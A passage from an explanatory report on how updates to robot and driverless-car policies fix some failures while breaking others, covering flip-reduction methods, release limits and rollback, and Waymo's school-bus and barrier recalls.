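A stricter limit preserves more old answers but allows less of the new skill. The veto also cannot correct wrong answers, whereas ordinary fine-tuning corrected 33 of them.

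A comparable update for a robot would keep the old policy and add a monitor that can stop it. This would rule out new faulty movements but could not fix a missed grasp.

None of these flip-penalty experiments used a robot. To adapt the method, developers could record the old policy's successful rollouts and penalise the new version for choosing different actions at the same moments. But a small difference in action can make the robot drop a cup, while a very different path can still succeed. The penalty would be a rough substitute for the flip rate, so developers would still have to run both versions and count the flips.

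### Preserving margins

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) studies updates that add new classes to an image classifier. The classifier scores every class and picks the highest. The margin is the gap between the correct class's score and the next-highest score. New classes compete with the old ones and shrink these margins, so even a confident correct prediction can flip to a wrong one.

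One training method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes during training. Suppose a picture shows a dog, an old class. The classifier scores it 3.0 for dog and 2.5 for wolf, a new class, which gives dog a probability of 62% if these are the only two classes. With a bonus of 1 for wolf, dog's probability falls to 38%, so training has to increase dog's lead over wolf in the scores before the bonus. After training, developers remove the bonus, and dog keeps the larger lead.

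The model learns less about the new classes because the bonus replaces part of what it would otherwise have to learn. To compensate, Ricci and colleagues also distil correct predictions from the old model and from another new model trained without the bonus, which requires an additional full training run.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, the version of the method that compares probabilities lowered the flip rate from 14.04% to 9.26%. The error rate fell from 40.4% to 34.3% on the original classes but only from 39.1% to 38.6% over all classes, which implies that it rose on the new classes. On ImageNet, the flip rate fell from 9.15% to 6.09% and the overall error rate hardly changed.

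Ricci and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Their method needs separate scores for old and new classes, which flow-matching policies don't have.

### RADIUM's alternating search and repair

In *RADIUM*, an earlier robotics method, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) search for relocated failures during the repair. They warn that known failures become outdated as soon as developers repair a policy, just as the first detectors in *RoboCoEvo* became outdated.

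RADIUM keeps a group of candidate policies and a group of scenes in which they fail. In each round, it first samples repaired policies with a probability proportional to

p₀(θ; θ<sub>old</sub>) × exp(−(1/n) Σ [J(θ, φᵢ) − J\*]₊).

J(θ, φᵢ) is the cost of running policy θ in scene φᵢ, such as a penalty for a collision. A cost of J\* or more counts as a failure. The brackets with a plus sign stand for a smooth function that mainly penalises costs above J\*. The first factor favours policies close to the old one, and the second favours policies that do well in the n known failure scenes.

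RADIUM then samples new scenes that are both likely to occur and likely to make the repaired policies fail, and uses them in the next round of repair. It gradually gives severe failures more influence over the search. Sampling many scenes instead of looking only for the worst one makes the policy less likely to overfit to one kind of failure.

Dawson and colleagues tested RADIUM on simulated robot swarms, drone formations and other control problems, and on hardware that included a one-tenth-scale car with a camera. They report up to a fivefold improvement in the safety of a camera-based policy on hardware, but they did not test VLAs. The method needs a simulator and many runs, and it works most efficiently if the simulator can calculate how a small change in the policy or scene affects the cost. Staying close to the old policy limits new learning, and it is the formula's only protection for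 old successes outside the sampled scenes, so developers still need a regression suite.

### Do repeated repairs reduce the total?

The evidence is mixed on whether every repair merely moves errors elsewhere. The loss of old LIBERO tasks during fine-tuning and the collapses under reinforcement learning support this pessimistic view, but several studies of repeated repairs do not.

In a separate F4R experiment, three cycles raised success at stacking bowls from 30% to 80%, then 90%, then 95%. Yu and colleagues list a different newly observed problem for each cycle: the order of the bowls, their placement, and the lighting. Total failures fell even as the kind of failure changed. With 20 trials per version, only the first gain is clearly too large to be chance. On the fruit task, success rose from 40% to 100% in the first cycle and stayed there for the next two. In *RoboCoEvo*, total failures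 also fell in both rounds on all three benchmarks. But these studies mainly measured the tasks they were repairing, so they provide little evidence about losses on other tasks.

A simple calculation can reconcile the two views. Suppose each update cures a share r of the current failures and breaks a share s of the current successes. If f is the failure rate before the update, the rate afterwards is

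(1 − r)f + s(1 − f).

If each update fixes 80% of failures (r = 0.8) and breaks 10% of successes (s = 0.1), a starting failure rate of 50% falls to 15%, then 11.5%, and levels off at about 11%. After that, each update fixes about 9 cases in 100 and breaks about 9 others. The early rounds look like the F4R results, while the later ones match the pessimistic reading that updates only relocate failures.

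If each update fixes a fraction r of failures and breaks a fraction s of successes, the failure rate levels off at s / (r + s). A remedy that lowers s can therefore be worthwhile even if it slows new learning. Suppose a policy fails half the time, and a remedy reduces s from 0.1 to 0.02 but also reduces r from 0.8 to 0.5. After one update, the failure rate is 26% with the remedy and 15% without it. After three, it is about 9% with the remedy and 11% without it, and with the remedy it eventually levels off at just under 4%. Real updates won't have constant rates, but developers can estimate r and s for each one from a paired run, after allowing for the flips that an unchanged policy would also produce.

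## Release decisions and what happened after updates to deployed vehicles

Once a test suite has shown what an update gained and lost, someone has to decide whether to deploy the new version on working robots. Developers should set separate limits before they run the suite, because an average can hide one serious new failure behind many small repairs. The suite may still miss something, and field data may not show clearly whether an update worked. The best-documented public example is a software fix by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, was still examining the fix a year later.

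### A better average and a refused update

Suppose an invented household policy has a suite of 400 cases, all about equally common in normal use. The old version passes 320 and the new one 344. The update gains 44 cases and loses 20, which gives a McNemar p-value of about 0.004, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. The developers had set three limits in advance:

| Rule | Limit | New version | Met? |
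|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that must never fail, such as a hand beside the gripper (10 cases, 30 runs each) | 0 failures | 0 failures | Yes |
| Lost successes, each multiplied by its severity | 40 points | 56 points | No |
| Confident failures that the monitor misses | 8, as in the old version | 13 | No |

In 16 of the 20 lost cases, the robot only puts something in the wrong place, which has a severity of 1. In the other four it knocks over a glass, which has a severity of 10, so the losses add 56 points of harm. The 44 gains each fix a failure with a severity of 1, which removes 44 points. The update raises the success rate from 80% to 86% but increases the harm from failures by 12 points, so the developers reject it.

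The four knocked-over glasses could have been bad luck, so the developers run each case ten more times. The old version knocks over a glass in 2 of 40 runs and the new version in 33. Chance matters more for the minor losses. Rerunning the old version produces about 15 of them without any update. The limit of 40 points, a kind of non-inferiority margin weighted by harm, allows for these.

The result depends on the severity scores, so developers need to set those in advance too. If a knocked-over glass counted as only twice as bad as a misplaced cup, the losses would total 24 points and the update would meet the second limit. Rejecting the update also means giving up its 44 repairs. The developers could train on more examples with glasses and try again. They could also release the new version only for tasks without glassware, if it meets the limit on missed confident failures there.

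The sum excludes cases that must never fail, because placing more cups correctly doesn't make up for injuring someone's hand. Even after 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, which is far too high for injuries, so the robot also needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the policy, such as a force limit.

### Limited release and rollback

A team can first deploy a version that meets every limit to a few randomly chosen robots and keep the old version on the rest, so that a change of season or customers affects both versions. Five robots making 40 attempts a day each would need 15 days to complete 3,000 attempts. If none failed, that would rule out a failure rate above about 0.1%.

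Developers should decide before the trial which events will end it, such as a single failure in the never-fail group or a third broken glass. If one occurs, the robots return to the old version, a step called rollback. To roll back quickly, developers must keep the old weights, the code that runs them and the monitor fitted to them. Rollback also brings back every failure the update had fixed.

Sometimes it is better to restrict what robots do until a fix is ready. When Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened their weather limits and updated their maps while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA. All affected cars had these interim changes by 20 April 2026.

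### Waymo and stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, explains why some of its cars did not. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the lights were still flashing.

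By Waymo's account, an update to one part of the software caused an older feature to malfunction. Testing both releases on simulated scenes with stopped school buses might have caught this, but only if the scenes had triggered the same error. The gradual release did not expose the fault in time, because the August software reached most of the fleet in mid-September and the first event that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on 22 September.

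Waymo does not say whether the fault lay in a learned component, and the report mentions only changes to the "method". Neural networks are often used to predict the behaviour of other road users, so a retrained model may well have been involved.

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in these events and found the behaviour. On 30 October, a safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The updated cars no longer prioritise getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. The update also changed other parts of how they behave around school buses. Waymo doesn't mention going back to the earlier release. The last of the 12 citations Waymo linked to the fault was on 14 November.

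The Austin school district, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, continued to record violations after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that its updates were in place. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News) reports that the district counted five after the letter. These five are weak evidence against the fix because the district's memo dates from 20 November, and some cars did not have the new software until the 17th. Later violations are stronger evidence. *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (FOX 7 Austin, 2026) reports 24 violations for the school year, the latest on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

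The district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had a better fix. Waymo refused. When it announced the recall in December, it said its recent updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That month, the district also lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, the district's transport director told School Transportation News.

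The violation of 12 January had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall report. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

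In the fault that Waymo described, the car moved on its own decision. In January, the car requested help and got a wrong answer, so this was probably not a confident error by the car. A count of violations does not distinguish the two cases. Remote workers may also have given wrong answers before the November update, so the January case does not show that the update moved the failure to them. Waymo would have to search its older records to find out. Other late violations may have had other causes. On 19 December, a car appeared to slow down without stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to a video described in The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*.

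On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed and is still looking for the causes of the later incidents.

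Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. Austin reported five violations between the end of the rollout and mid-January, including one on 14 January that the NTSB lists. At that pace, there would have been about ten more in April, May, September and October, so if Waymo's account is complete, a later change probably helped. But the claim comes from Waymo, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police confirm it.

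### A remedy that appears to have held

Waymo had issued another recall in May 2025 because its cars sometimes hit gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 such collisions, none with injuries. Waymo says the cars either detected the barriers badly or responded badly to them, and again doesn't say whether a learned component was at fault. It claims the new software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of a collision, but gives no rate.

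| | School buses | Gates and chains |
|---|---|---|
| Events linked to the fault | 12 citations | 16 collisions |
| Rollout of the fix | 5 to 17 November 2025 | 7 November to 26 December 2024 |
| Last event in the recall report | 14 November 2025 | 11 December 2024 |
| Time from end of rollout to recall report | 23 days | 137 days |
| NHTSA's later action | Opened an inquiry into the remedy | Closed its investigation |

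Neither report lists any events after the rollout, but they differ mainly in how long Waymo had watched the updated cars. The 16 barrier collisions were spread over about two years, so an unchanged rate would have produced about three more in the next 137 days, with about a 5% chance of none. The lack of later collisions is reasonable evidence that the barrier fix worked, assuming Waymo would have listed any, and it is stronger if the fleet was driving more by then.

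NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing Waymo's recalls and its own analysis of the available data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). The decision supports the view that the remedy worked, but the public still has no collision rates comparing the old and new software. There were also no independent cameras monitoring gates, as there were for Austin's buses.

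The evidence for two other fixes is less complete. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024) describes an investigation into two rear-end crashes caused by sudden braking in a fleet of about 500 vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company. NHTSA closed the case after Zoox presented what the agency called data "demonstrating a resolution". Because there had been only two crashes, a few months without another would be weak evidence, so the conclusion depends on Zoox's unpublished braking data. General Motors' Cruise had far more events to compare. ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise autonomous vehicles after recall* gives 7,632 reports of hard braking, and Cruise's data showed fewer of them after its updates, which suggests that the updates reduced the problem but doesn't show that they eliminated it.

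Carrier Management (2025) reports that Zoox later recalled 270 vehicles because they could wrongly predict the movement of a car approaching slowly from the side. Nothing in the public record connects this recall to the braking update, although a vehicle that brakes less readily could, in principle, get into more crashes of another kind.

### Counting incidents against exposure

The school-bus incidents after November show that the fix did not remove every violation, but they don't show that it had no effect. Waymo's faulty release was widespread for about two months before the fix was complete, and NHTSA's query came almost a year later. Suppose 16 incidents happened in 8 school weeks before the fix and 24 in 36 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell from 2 to 0.67. The total is confidential in NHTSA's filing, according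 to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures.

Miles are a better measure of exposure than weeks if the fleet is growing, but most miles involve no school bus. Transport Topics, in *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, quotes NHTSA's figure of about 2 million miles a week. Suppose a fleet drives that far every week and meets 50 stopped school buses a week in July and 2,000 in September. If it wrongly passes 1% of them, the expected number of violations rises from 0.5 to 20 a week. The rate per mile is then 40 times higher, even though the software and the rate per encounter are the same.

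The encounter count must not depend only on the car's own perception. If a car never recognises a bus, its log contains neither an encounter nor a violation, and the software looks better than it is. Cameras on the buses avoid this problem if they also count the cars that stopped. During a rollout, developers need to sort encounters by software version, because the old and new versions are on the road at the same time.

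The same number of violations can be weak or strong evidence of a change, depending on the number of encounters. If an old version has 12 violations in 1,000 encounters and the new one has 5 in another 1,000, the p-value for the difference is 0.14. If the new version's 5 violations came from 3,000 encounters, the p-value is below 0.001.

Comparisons with human drivers need the same care. Austin's police issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles in the period when Waymo's received 24, and an assistant police chief told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of those cited in the first semester did not receive a second violation. He was right that Waymo's cars had repeated the offence, but a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does. Neither comparison shows whether Waymo's cars pass buses more or less often per encounter than people do.

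Field data can reveal failures that no test designer expected. For example, a test of the driving software alone would not have included a remote worker giving the wrong answer. Field data also includes rare events at the rate they occur in real traffic. But nobody can rerun the events of 12 January with the old software. Even if a company randomly assigns the two versions to cars, it compares similar groups of encounters rather than the same ones. It can rebuild an encounter in a simulator and run both versions there, but the simulator may not be accurate.

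### Updating a fleet of robots

Robot arms working on the same task in many places can collect experience much faster than a laboratory with a few arms. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), up to 96 two-armed robots improved a shared version of π0 by learning from their own attempts. Operators reset the scenes and marked each attempt as a success or failure. For each failure, a program took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end and searched the successful attempts for similar moments. Training then used those successful moments more often and never imitated the failed actions. The robots received the updated policy while training continued.

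The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data. The average success rate across five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. Using 96 robots raised the success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box from 79.2% to 98.3%.

But some updates made the policy worse. Training with only eight robots lowered success on phone packing and on assembling a stool, perhaps because they collected too few kinds of successful attempt. With 16 robots, success at phone packing rose to 86.7%, but changes to the training method could reverse the gain:

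| Phone packing policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before learning from fleet experience | 79.2% |
| Full method, 16 robots | 86.7% |
| Without the search for similar moments | 64.2% |
| Without the actions just before and after those moments | 57.5% |
| New policy sent to the robots every 100 training steps instead of 500 | 75.0% |

The last decline could be due to chance, but the two larger ones are too big to be. Automatically installing every new version could therefore put a worse policy on every robot in a fleet within hours.

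The study reports success rates but not lost capabilities. Each task had its own policy, as in *RoboCoEvo*'s household tests, so the results don't show whether learning to pack phones damages a skill such as folding clothes. They also don't show negative flips, where an updated policy fails a case the earlier one handled. The best phone-packing policy still failed 2 of 120 attempts, and the update may or may not have introduced those failures.

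A fleet of this size could help answer such questions. During one day of training, the 96 robots completed about 24 attempts a minute, so they could make 3,000 in just over two hours. Developers could freeze the old and new policies, randomly assign each to half the robots, and compare even fairly rare failures within a day. They would need to record which version each robot was running, since robots in this study could be on different versions at the same time.
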